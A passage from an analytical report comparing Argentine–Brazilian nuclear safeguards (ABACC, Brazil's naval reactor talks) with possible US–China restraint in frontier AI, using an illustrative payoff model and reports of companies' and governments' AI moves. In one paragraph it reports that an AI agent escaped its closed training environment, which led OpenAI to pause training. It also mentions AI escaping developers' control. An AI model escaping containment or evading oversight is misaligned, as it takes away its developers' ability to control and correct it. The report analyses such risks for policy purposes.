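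Argentina and Brazil had already removed one of the main rewards for signing an Additional Protocol. Until 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked its members only for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. That year it drew up specific conditions for buyers, including an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil, both members, insisted that the group recognise ABACC. The final text therefore allows a buyer, "pending" a protocol, to rely on an IAEA safeguards agreement that includes a regional system of accounting and control.

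Brazil's foreign ministry described this as an alternative to the protocol. Piet de Klerk, who chaired the group at the time, said the protocol was still the norm. Three specialists who knew the negotiations well took "pending" to express hope that both countries would eventually sign. De Klerk and the specialists interpret the wording better, but the text sets no deadline, so in practice Brazil has had what it wanted for fifteen years.

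Argentina could probably sign the protocol without Brazil, because signing is voluntary and would not take Argentina out of the Guadalajara agreement, on which the joint safeguards depend. Grupo Convergencia's warning is more plausible as a political forecast. IAEA inspectors would gain powers in Argentina that ABACC does not have in either country, which would make the joint agency less important there. Brazil would also face foreign pressure alone. Kassenova thought that Argentina would much prefer to decide jointly, but did not rule out Argentina moving first.

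Acting together helped Argentina and Brazil accept inspection in 1991, but it has since made it easier for them to refuse stricter inspection. Most of the Additional Protocol's drawbacks for Brazil, such as exposure of its centrifuge work, do not depend on what Argentina does. But as long as Argentina also waits, Brazil is not the only holdout of the two.

Brazil's position had not changed in 2026, when it told the NPT review conference that Additional Protocols were voluntary and that nobody could make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. In mid-2025, soon after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, La Nación's *Armas nucleares, fuente de tensión geopolítica* described Argentina's policy as adopting an Additional Protocol when Brazil was able to do so, and urged the two countries to lead an effort to strengthen IAEA safeguards.

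### Brazil's nuclear submarine

Brazil's navy plans to arm its first nuclear-powered submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, with conventional weapons. The agreements allow such a submarine, but inspectors cannot count or seal uranium inside a vessel at sea, and the design of a naval reactor's fuel reveals much about the submarine's performance. A government could in principle claim that uranium was on board after moving it to a secret plant.

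Brazil says it will use low-enriched uranium, which makes such a fraud much less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor core holds 2,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent. It would contain 100 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 75 kilograms the IAEA counts as a significant quantity at that enrichment. But a bomb-maker would still have to enrich the uranium much further, and every enrichment plant Brazil has declared is under safeguards. The danger would be greater if Brazil also had an enrichment plant that inspectors did not know about, a possibility the Additional Protocol is meant to address.

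Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement leaves the "special procedures" for naval fuel to negotiation. Nobody had ever worked out such procedures for a country without nuclear weapons. *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report by the IAEA's director general, covers the history of the talks up to that November, and later statements to the IAEA's board and the NPT conference continue the account nearly to the present.

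| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Brazil tells the IAEA that it wants to begin talks |
| May 2022 | Brazil submits its proposal, and talks with the IAEA and ABACC start the next day |
| October–November 2022 | IAEA staff visit the plants involved and present an outline of their own |
| May 2023 | Brazil sends the first design information, through ABACC |
| September 2024 | Brazil updates the design of a prototype reactor on land, and inspectors test a way of checking the building without seeing its secrets |
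| November 2025 | Japan tells the IAEA's board that the talks have accelerated |
| May 2026 | Brazil reports regular consultations, with the procedures still under development |

The IAEA wants good evidence that none of the fuel has gone into weapons. Brazil wants to protect the design of the reactor and its fuel, and details of how the submarine operates. IAEA staff have proposed technical measures to hide classified features of the fuel, but after more than four years the two sides have not announced an agreement.

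The submarine's delay leaves them plenty of time. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that it is 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. But the reactor is further along, and Article 13 also covers prototypes, so the navy may need the procedures for its reactor on land well before it launches the submarine. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva watched the assembly of the submarine's reactor at Aramar in August 2026 and promised more money, according to Correia (2026), in *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros*. The navy's nuclear programme had already received 4.5 times as much in 2025 as in 2024, which made it Brazil's largest military investment, ahead of its new fighter jets, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil's *Programa nuclear da Marinha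 lidera investimentos e supera Gripen em 2025* (2026).

Other governments are watching because they may want the same terms, or may have a neighbor that gets them. Australia, which is acquiring nuclear submarines with American and British help, is negotiating its own arrangement with the IAEA. An article at InDepthNews argues that the two cases will set precedents for others, perhaps including Japan and South Korea. When Brazil and the IAEA agree, the director general will send the text to the agency's board "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the board must approve it. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement by its mission in Vienna, Australia, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, supports that route and opposes any parallel process that would let other governments interfere in the technical work.

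ABACC takes part in the talks, and its inspectors at Brazilian plants are Argentines. Argentina therefore has a closer view of the controls on Brazil's naval reactor than any other country is likely to get. Kassenova says the submarine might make neighbours worry about Brazil's power. If Argentina became worried, it could ask its own specialists.

### What Argentina said it would do about a Brazilian bomb

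Argentina had the same kind of worry in the 2000s, after some senior Brazilians talked loosely about nuclear weapons. According to the December 2009 US embassy cable that Spektor describes, Argentine officials said that if Brazil built a bomb or left ABACC, Argentina would respond with something like a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

If we take the cable at face value, Argentina's renunciation of the bomb did not depend on Brazil's. In the earlier model, a state would respond this way if it thought the loss from being left behind (L) was small, or if it thought its own bomb would not make it safer. The cable fits the view that Argentina wanted to match Brazil's standing more than its weapons.

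An icebreaker would not have been an entirely innocent reply, however. Article 13 applies to any vehicle with a nuclear engine, so the project would have given Argentina a reason to take uranium out of routine inspection, as well as practice in building compact reactors. If Brazil had left the Guadalajara agreement, the joint safeguards would have ended, and Argentina would have been negotiating new ones with the IAEA. Argentina could have moved closer to a weapon without breaking a promise. On this reading, it would still have forgone the bomb, but whether it kept open the option of building one depended on Brazil.

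The cable does not support much more than that. The officials had reason to reassure the Americans, and they gave the same reply to two very different events. Brazil would pose far less danger if it left ABACC after a quarrel over inspections than if it had a tested weapon, and a later Argentine government facing that weapon might not feel bound by what its predecessors had told an embassy.

### Milei, Lula and the inspectors

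Javier Milei, Argentina's president since December 2023, gets on badly with Lula. Bachelin Sena (2026), in *Hacia una autonomía estratégica regional*, describes their differences as both ideological and personal. Milei has aligned Argentina with the United States and Israel, while Brazil remains active in BRICS, the group of emerging powers that includes China and Russia. Relations were also tense between 2019 and 2022, when the ideologies were reversed under Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Alberto Fernández in Argentina.

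The present distance will probably last for at least another year. Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reports that Lula won re-election on 25 October 2026 with 51.8 per cent of the valid vote. His opponent, Bolsonaro's son Flávio, called for the election to be annulled. Lula's new term begins in January 2027, and Milei's current term runs until that December.

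The two countries' nuclear policies have been diverging as well. In 2026 Argentina's atomic energy commission, the CNEA, published guidelines that rank four aims. Nuclear Engineering International reports these, in order, as exports, energy security, home-grown technology and regional leadership. If two aims conflict, the higher one takes priority. Regional leadership means making Argentina the main nuclear centre in Latin America, an ambition that Brazil might not welcome. The guidelines also invite private and foreign capital into an industry that the state has always paid for. The American company Nano Nuclear Energy plans to invest more than $230 million with a state firm to make nuclear fuel in the province of Formosa.

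Under the new policy, the government has turned away from CAREM, a small power reactor that Argentine engineers designed and had partly built, in favour of a design it thinks it can sell. Unions have protested against the changes. In September Argentina presented its export plans at the IAEA's general conference (Caldero, 2026, *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna*).

Argentina and the United States are also negotiating a new nuclear cooperation agreement to replace the one that expires in 2027, and officials who met in February 2026 promised to finish the text swiftly. The *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee* (2026), which Argentina's foreign ministry published in March, supports effective IAEA safeguards without mentioning the Additional Protocol. But the talks give the United States an opportunity to ask Argentina to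 sign it. The CNEA ranks exports above everything else, which would be a reason to sign, with or without Brazil, if American negotiators made that a condition. This seems the most likely way for Argentina and Brazil's common position to break down.

Brazil has kept a wider choice of nuclear partners. In one week in September 2026, its nuclear regulator signed memoranda with both its American and Russian counterparts, according to Petronotícias' *ANSN assina acordos com EUA e Rússia para ampliar cooperação*.

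So far none of this has visibly disrupted ABACC. It carried out 112 inspections in 2024, Milei's first full year, and 119 in 2025. A boycott or a funding cut would show up in these figures, though a loss of candour between the two governments probably would not.

Joint projects that need new money and decisions have done worse. The two countries set out to develop a research reactor together, each building its own version. Argentina's RA-10 is in its final tests and should operate fully in 2027, while in December 2025 Brazilian officials were still negotiating the contract for the next stage of Brazil's reactor. A shared ocean-monitoring satellite is more than five years late. Bachelin Sena credits ABACC with protecting technical cooperation from the effects of elections. ABACC's small budget must help, and so must the fact that its inspections continue by default. A president who wanted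 to stop them would have to explain why to both the IAEA and the other country.

### Three conditions for a copy

No other pair of countries has set up a nuclear inspectorate like ABACC, although people have suggested one for several regions. In December 2014 Dunlap asked the agency's two planning directors, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, what had made theirs possible. They named technical alignment, confidence between the two countries' political and military leaders, and a willingness to accept strict inspection.

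From the mid-1980s, specialists from both countries spent years on the dull work of making their accounting systems compatible. Peixoto said the presidents could decide to create an agency only after this work. Fernández Moreno thought that confidence had also begun among engineers and technicians and had spread from them to the politicians. This account is incomplete, because presidents opened the secret plants and later asked for a joint agency.

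Willingness to be inspected is the rarest of the three. Dunlap counts 114 countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones but only two in ABACC. Most countries in those zones have never had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so they give up little by promising not to build a bomb, and they have no sensitive plant for a neighbour to inspect.

The three conditions explain more about how officials built the agency than about why governments wanted it, so two other rivals could meet all three and still have no reason to create one. Argentina and Brazil wanted to escape export controls and foreign suspicion, and neither was giving up a weapon.

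### When one side already has the bomb

In the Middle East and Korea, one side has nuclear weapons and its rival does not. Dunlap thinks this imbalance makes an agency like ABACC unlikely in either place. The earlier model, with the same invented numbers (A = 3, C = 4, P = 2, L = 10), helps show why.

The armed state starts with A − C + P = 1, and its unarmed rival with −10. If both renounce nuclear weapons and each sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will cheat undetected, each expects −1, so the armed state loses 2 and the unarmed one gains 9. Both would be better off only if the unarmed state gave the armed one something worth between 2 and 9. Argentina and Brazil needed no such transfer because they started from similar positions.

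Inspectors would also have a harder job. Every material balance begins with an opening stock. Argentina and Brazil had practically no bomb material in 1991, so neither could have hidden a bomb's worth of plutonium when it declared its opening stock. Suppose instead that a country had secretly made 500 kilograms of plutonium, with records accurate to 2 per cent. Even if it handed everything over honestly, inspectors would be unsure about 10 kilograms, which is more than enough for a bomb. Its rival would have to accept that doubt, and greater doubt makes any agreement riskier.

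South Korea has shown some interest in ABACC's methods. In 2006, its nuclear control institute signed a technical cooperation agreement with the agency on accounting and control, which renews automatically every two years. North Korea has shown no wish to join anything similar. Its weapons are also meant to deter the United States, so a promise from South Korea alone would remove only part of its reason for having them.

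Peixoto thought that parts of ABACC's system might work in the Middle East, where Israel is the only nuclear power. Fernández Moreno was more doubtful that the system would take hold anywhere else. ABACC reports that one of its officers, Christian Elechosa, presented the Argentine and Brazilian experience to a United Nations committee working on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

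Recent events in the Middle East have made inspection less attractive. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021, and in June 2025 it fought a twelve-day war with Israel. Brazil warned the NPT conference in 2026 that verification would suffer gravely if governments came to regard inspected plants as legitimate targets. That seems right, because an inspector's report gives a plant's location and contents, and a government that expects an attack has good reason to keep both secret. Argentina and Brazil planned for war in the 1970s, but by the time they exchanged lists of their nuclear plants, neither expected the other to bomb them.

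### Two armed neighbours

India and Pakistan are more evenly matched than the Koreas, since both have nuclear weapons. Dunlap wonders whether this might make them better candidates, and suggests that living side by side as nuclear powers for almost 25 years has required a good deal of mutual confidence. But mutual fear of retaliation, which requires no trust, would explain it equally well. Kassenova contrasts the animosity that drives their arms race with the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil, which never became an arms race.

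Equal terms would also leave problems unsolved between India and Pakistan. If both kept their weapons, joint inspectors could check only the civilian plants, which are not either government's main worry. If both gave them up, each would have to trust the other's account of its past production. India would also want to know what China, a larger nuclear power, planned to do.

Outside pressure pushed Argentina and Brazil towards accepting inspection, but it has weakened India's incentive to do the same. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at the urging of the United States, exempted India from its rules, and India gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons and leaving many of its plants uninspected. India would gain little more by sharing an inspectorate with Pakistan.

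Demand for regional inspectorates could still grow. Peixoto and Fernández Moreno expected that within perhaps 30 years the IAEA would have too many plants to inspect by itself. Kassenova suggests that ABACC might then take on more of the work, or even serve other countries in its region, although it would need a new legal basis, more money and inspectors from beyond Argentina and Brazil. The easiest countries to serve would be those with no dangerous rival, and serving them would save the IAEA some work but would not settle any conflict.

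Even Argentina and Brazil have found the model hard to reuse. Bachelin Sena proposes a joint agency for lithium, niobium and seabed minerals, with mutual verification borrowed from ABACC and a budget of $2–3 million a year, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The two countries shared a roughly equal interest in avoiding nuclear proliferation, whereas in minerals they compete for the same foreign investors. Argentines have also often worried that Brazil, with its bigger economy, would dominate any joint body.

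## What rivals in frontier AI would be giving up

Argentina and Brazil gave up little that worked or that they could afford. The United States and China would be holding back a technology that works, makes money and interests both their militaries, so the same kind of bargain would require them to give up more. How much more depends partly on whether the conditions that kept the sacrifice small in South America also apply to them. It also depends on a danger absent from the nuclear case, that a frontier AI project could badly harm the country that builds it.

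### What AI is worth whoever else has it

A nuclear explosive had almost no civil use. Argentina and Brazil spent years defending a right to blast canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, but neither ever did. Under the agreements, they kept what did have civil value, such as reactors, fuel plants and trained engineers. In the earlier model, A is what a capability is worth whatever the rival does, and it was close to zero for the part that the two countries renounced.

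Rivals in frontier AI would be giving up a lot. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, called for limits on how capable AI may become. In the same essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credit AI with speeding up science, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening national security, and they call it imperative to keep building smarter systems. They have a product to sell, but some of the evidence for AI's benefits does not depend on their word. Earlier that month AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions the proof as one reason excitement and fear about AI had both reached new highs.

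AI also becomes valuable earlier in its development than nuclear weapons do. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper on technology races, argue that almost building a nuclear weapon has little value, whereas each advance in AI is useful immediately, for uses from defence to marking homework. They probably understate the value of an unfinished bomb programme, since a government could hope to gain diplomatically just by looking capable. But a country that stopped developing AI at any point would lose whatever the next advance would have earned, while one that stopped halfway to a bomb lost no income.

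### Whether the dangerous part can be given up by itself

Argentina and Brazil could give up nuclear weapons and keep their civilian nuclear industries. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that AI can be divided in the same way. Their chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match people at most valuable mental work.

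Vaynman and Volpe argue that the same AI system often serves both civil and military purposes. With small changes, a network of drones that monitors crops could scout for an army or attack its enemies. They think AI will shorten such conversions from months to hours. Nuclear technology was easier to isolate, because an inspector in a power station learned little about the host's tanks or aircraft. An inspector of a leading AI model might need to see algorithms and training data that matter to the host's whole economy and armed forces.

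Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that requires military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running on special hardware or carrying a digital watermark. States would give up very little under this plan, but it would not limit AI itself or slow the race to build more capable models.

Their contrast with nuclear technology is slightly oversimplified. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far the operator enriches the uranium. An AI agreement could likewise allow the technology but limit how far anyone develops it. Altman and Brockman propose a similar limit for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

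*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a plan for AI companies to agree on shared limits to how capable AI may be relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The essay does not say where that limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

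A limit like this would let everyone keep the AI they already have and much of what they could still build, so it resembles the South American bargain more closely than a ban on frontier AI would. But uranium enrichment has a wide gap between the level most reactors need and the level bombs need, and nobody has found such a gap in AI. The most capable systems are likely to be both the most useful and the most dangerous, so whenever rivals lowered the limit for safety, they would also give up something people want.

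### How much each side fears the other's lead

In 2009 Argentine officials told American diplomats that their country would respond to a Brazilian bomb with something like a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to plan such a mild response to the other's superintelligence. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Stafford and Trager quote an American national commission as saying that the United States "must win" the competition in AI, and note China's stated aim to lead the world by 2030. They expect an AI race to be more competitive than earlier arms races because nobody can predict what the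 winner would be able to do.

How much a state would lose by falling behind in AI is disputed. In the 2025 collection, James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power disarm another. The attacker would have to find and destroy every weapon on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender used decoys and moved its missiles. If he is right, China could fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to invade.

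Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in the same volume that a government might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The two views are compatible, because a government can act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor, thinks stability depends on what leaders expect of AI, regardless of what it can do. He advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential, but admits that the US government has less influence over public expectations than companies, which exaggerate to attract investment. Officials in both capitals therefore probably see a larger L, the loss from being left behind, than officials in Buenos Aires or Brasília ever did.

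### When a project endangers its own country

An Argentine bomb would mainly have endangered Argentina's neighbours and enemies. Advanced AI may also endanger the country that makes it, by escaping its developers' control or helping a terrorist build a weapon that kills people there. Stafford and Trager give a mild example from 2010, when automated trading programs drove a wave of selling that briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the stock market.

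AI companies have begun to act on such worries about their own systems. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Amodei feared AI might soon be able to build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. He delayed the first stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

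The basic formula has no place for this danger. Let R be the damage that each state expects to suffer from such accidents and misuse if both pursue the capability. Let S be the damage it can still expect from a rival that breaks its promise and pursues the capability alone. When both states pursue, each gets A − C − R, where C is the cost of the programme. When both promise restraint, a state that keeps its word gets 0 if the rival is honest and −(L + S) if the rival cheats undetected, which happens with probability q. The price of restraint is the difference between the two average payoffs:

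A − C − R + q(L + S)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Let A = 30, C = 4, R = 10, L = 40, S = 5 and q = 0.1. The price is then

30 − 4 − 10 + 0.1 × (40 + 5) = 20.5

In the nuclear example, the price for the same q was zero. Here it falls to zero only if the expected damage is about three times as large, since with R = 30.5 the sum is 30 − 4 − 30.5 + 4.5 = 0. If the danger from a lone project stays at half of R, the break-even value of R is slightly higher, about 31.6.

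Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of what matters most.

| Change to the example | Price of restraint |
|---|---|
| None | 20.5 |
| The state stops alone, while its rival goes on | 61 |
| Neither project is dangerous to its own side (R = 0, S = 0) | 30 |
| Being left behind is less serious (L = 10) | 17.5 |
| The rival is certain to be honest (q = 0) | 16 |
| The state forgoes only AI above a limit (A = 8) | −1.5 |
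| The shared danger is much greater (R = 30.5) | 0 |

In this example, a rival's promise lowers the price of restraint from 61 to 20.5, but the price would still be 16 if the two states trusted each other completely. With these values, each state would rather race than see both stop, the case earlier called deadlock, and inspection cannot change that. The price falls below zero if the two sides can keep most of AI's value and give up only the part above a limit. The estimate in that row is optimistic, because it assumes that stopping at the limit removes all the danger and saves the programme's full cost.

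### Is the danger great enough?

R is an average, so a small chance of an enormous loss can make it large. If each state would lose 1,000 on this scale in a catastrophe, a 1 per cent chance of one gives the R of 10 in the example, and a chance of about 3 per cent is enough to make restraint worthwhile. Two people reasoning purely from self-interest could therefore disagree about whether to stop because their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by only two percentage points.

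Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. They think every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. Brundage's case for restraint depends less on superintelligence. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. Fearon also worries that AI will give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. His view weakens the case for racing, because the lead would be worth less than advocates of racing think and both sides would face the danger.

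Some opponents of restraint think the danger is small. President Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi Jinping has said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In the example, a leader who puts R and S at zero faces a price of 30, even if a more worried counterpart faces one of 20.5. Xi also gives up little by expressing caution as long as Trump refuses to join him.

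Others accept that AI is dangerous but think the danger comes mainly from the rival's projects. Bessent's remark about Chinese models suggests this view. To an official who holds it, staying ahead is itself a safety measure, and a larger danger is a reason to speed up. Here too the formula weighs against restraint, because the official would count only the rival's share of the damage and expect an American lead to reduce it.

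Sarah Kreps, also writing in the 2025 collection, raises a different objection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. If she is right, restraint would prolong the uncertainty, a drawback the formula leaves out. Her argument depends on the race being open, but the collection's editors remark that competition may make openness less likely.

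Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on distrust. They think states could agree on rules for AI only if a cheat could neither hide its advantage for long nor gain much from it. They expect the leading powers to stay close enough for both conditions to hold. Stafford and Trager assume nearly the opposite, that the first state to reach a certain threshold wins a lasting prize and the other is harmed by losing. If cheating could win such a prize, even a small q would be frightening. If L were 400 instead of 40, the price in the example would be 56.5.

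People's actions so far suggest that they take R seriously but don't think it is anywhere near A. Anthropic gave something up by delaying, as did OpenAI by pausing, and OpenAI says its pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Anthropic's delay is a matter of weeks, and both companies are still building more capable models. Neither government has given up any AI capability that it wanted.

### Outside pressure and shortage of money

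The United States penalised Argentina and Brazil for refusing full inspection and later offered them technology in exchange for further commitments. No stronger power can put similar pressure on the United States and China. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, but either country can veto anything the council proposes. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

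The United States, as a competitor, does penalise China's pursuit of AI. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. In the formula, these controls raise C for China alone. If they added 5 to C, China's price of restraint would fall to 15.5 and America's would stay at 20.5.

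That could make a bargain harder to reach, since the side with less to lose from restraint would be giving way under pressure from the other. The American offers to Argentina and Brazil rewarded them for accepting limits, whereas Bessent defended the chip controls without offering to lift them in return for Chinese restraint. He also said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Argentina and Brazil reacted to Carter's export law in much the same way, by working harder on enrichment at home. Vaynman and Volpe think the controls have already failed to stop China from approaching parity, and cite the competitive models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

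The two South American programmes were also short of money by 1990, when inflation was out of control in both countries. AI projects are easier to fund, because companies can sell each advance as a product while they work on the next. Stafford and Trager noted in 2022 that governments such as China's were spending billions of dollars a year on AI research, and private companies have also spent heavily. If investors suddenly lost confidence, funding could become scarce in the United States, but China might not be affected at the same time. In 1990, by contrast, Argentina and Brazil were both in crisis, which gave them a reason to cut back together.

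### More than two parties

Argentina and Brazil could reach an agreement on their own because no other country in the region had a comparable nuclear programme. Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between the United States and China would be insufficient because it would leave out the European Union and other governments. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems and compete with one another inside each country. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind careless ones.

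Each additional party makes restraint riskier for the rest. Suppose a state or company with the values in the example faces four rivals instead of one. Each has a 10 per cent chance of cheating undetected, independently of the others, and cheating by any one of them causes the full loss. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, and the price of restraint rises from 20.5 to about 31.5.

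Governments can reduce the number of separate decisions by regulating companies on their own territory. China's government already has close ties to its technology companies, and Stafford and Trager note that the United States could in principle nationalise a technology important to its security. A milder approach is to give companies a commercial reason to support an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe describe how the American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons because companies shut out of regulated markets could have lost $600 million a year. AI companies might accept rules for a similar reason if large governments bought only from those that complied. This would work better for the AI that governments buy than for a company's most advanced research, which may stay internal for months.

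### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council called it AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

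*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported at the time that the dialogue was to meet by November. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik International quoted Bessent as saying that it had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. He also said that competition over AI would not affect this agreement. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

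The agreement on military decisions is a real commitment, and keeping a human involved would be valuable in a crisis. But it covers only how the two armies use AI, so both countries can still build whatever they like. They give up almost nothing by signing it, since few generals want to let a machine decide to start a war. Argentina and Brazil also began with promises that required little sacrifice, and the habit of meeting proved useful later. By that stage, however, they had settled the river dispute and were not trying to cut off each other's supplies. Bessent, by contrast, defended the new chip controls in the same interview in which he praised the agreement.

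### Sharing technology as payment

When the price of restraint is above zero, someone has to compensate the states that hold back. Two equal rivals cannot compensate each other. In the example, mutual restraint leaves each state 20.5 worse off, so neither has a gain from which to pay the other. A payment makes more sense if only one side stops, because the other still gets the benefits of AI and can share some of them.

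Stafford and Trager study this kind of bargain in a model of a race between a leader and a laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes a failure that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period.

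Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race starts again. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying to develop it. Both suffer fewer failures, since only one is experimenting.

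Money would not work as well as shared technology. Once the laggard could no longer catch up, the leader would have no reason to keep paying it. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader instead paid one large sum in advance, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

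Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on the gap between them and on how much ordinary advances in AI are worth. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the bargain or drop out without one. If they are worth more, the laggard will keep researching however far behind it is, unless the leader offers it something better. The leader will share only while the laggard might still win, and the laggard will accept only if it would probably lose. In one numerical example, the bargain works when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to race when the gap is one, and the leader prefers to race when it is three or more.

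Raising the stakes of the final prize can make this middle range possible, because a leader with more to lose will share more readily to keep a close rival out of the race. But if ordinary AI is valuable enough, both states will race whatever the gap between them. This is the most discouraging result for the present case, since the everyday value of AI is large and rising. It is also unclear which side of the middle range the United States and China are on. Bessent's opinion of Chinese chips suggests a wide gap, while Vaynman and Volpe expect rough parity.

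In the earlier example, a state that races gets 30 − 4 − 10 = 16. If it stops while its rival continues, it gets the value of the shared technology, minus its remaining loss from being behind, minus 5 for the danger from the rival's project. Stopping is therefore as good as racing only if the technology is worth at least 21 more than the remaining loss. Even if the technology were worth 28, nearly everything AI offers in the example, the loss from being behind would have to fall from 40 to 7. A state that expected to lose the race anyway would settle for less.

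In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide the benefits that could be shared into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. They suggest that sharing could make a race less intense by making losing seem less harmful, and that leading states could make access conditional on common safety standards.

None of the three would suit China well. Sharing chips and training methods would do most to reduce its fear of being left behind, but would also help it race if the deal collapsed. Access to American systems would provide much of AI's everyday value, but would leave China dependent on a rival that could switch them off. Profits are the most flexible form of payment, but because they are money, the problem that Stafford and Trager describe applies to them.

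A benefit offered in return for restraint also has to be something the other side would not get anyway. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded freely available models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. If the market already spreads the benefits, a government has less to offer. But this also makes falling behind less damaging, so it may make the race somewhat less urgent even without a bargain.

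Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, as they do in the technology-sharing bargain. He lists technology exchange between American and Chinese companies as one possibility, though he considers this approach more promising at present for other countries than for China. American policy currently does the opposite, since the new chip controls withhold the kind of technology a leader would have to share.

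China would also have to accept that the United States would reach transformative AI first. Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the NPT, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and get help with civil nuclear technology in return. Argentina and Brazil could have accepted that bargain from 1968, but refused for more than two decades because the terms were unequal. Both countries were far weaker relative to the nuclear powers than China is relative to the United States.

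## Whether AI rivals could check each other

Under any deal to restrain AI, the United States and China would each need a way to check that the other was complying. ABACC's inspectors do this with scales, seals, cameras and a good knowledge of each other's industries. Much of that has a counterpart in AI. But nuclear inspection also relies on the fact that, unlike software, a kilogram of uranium can't be in two places at once.

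### What inspectors would count

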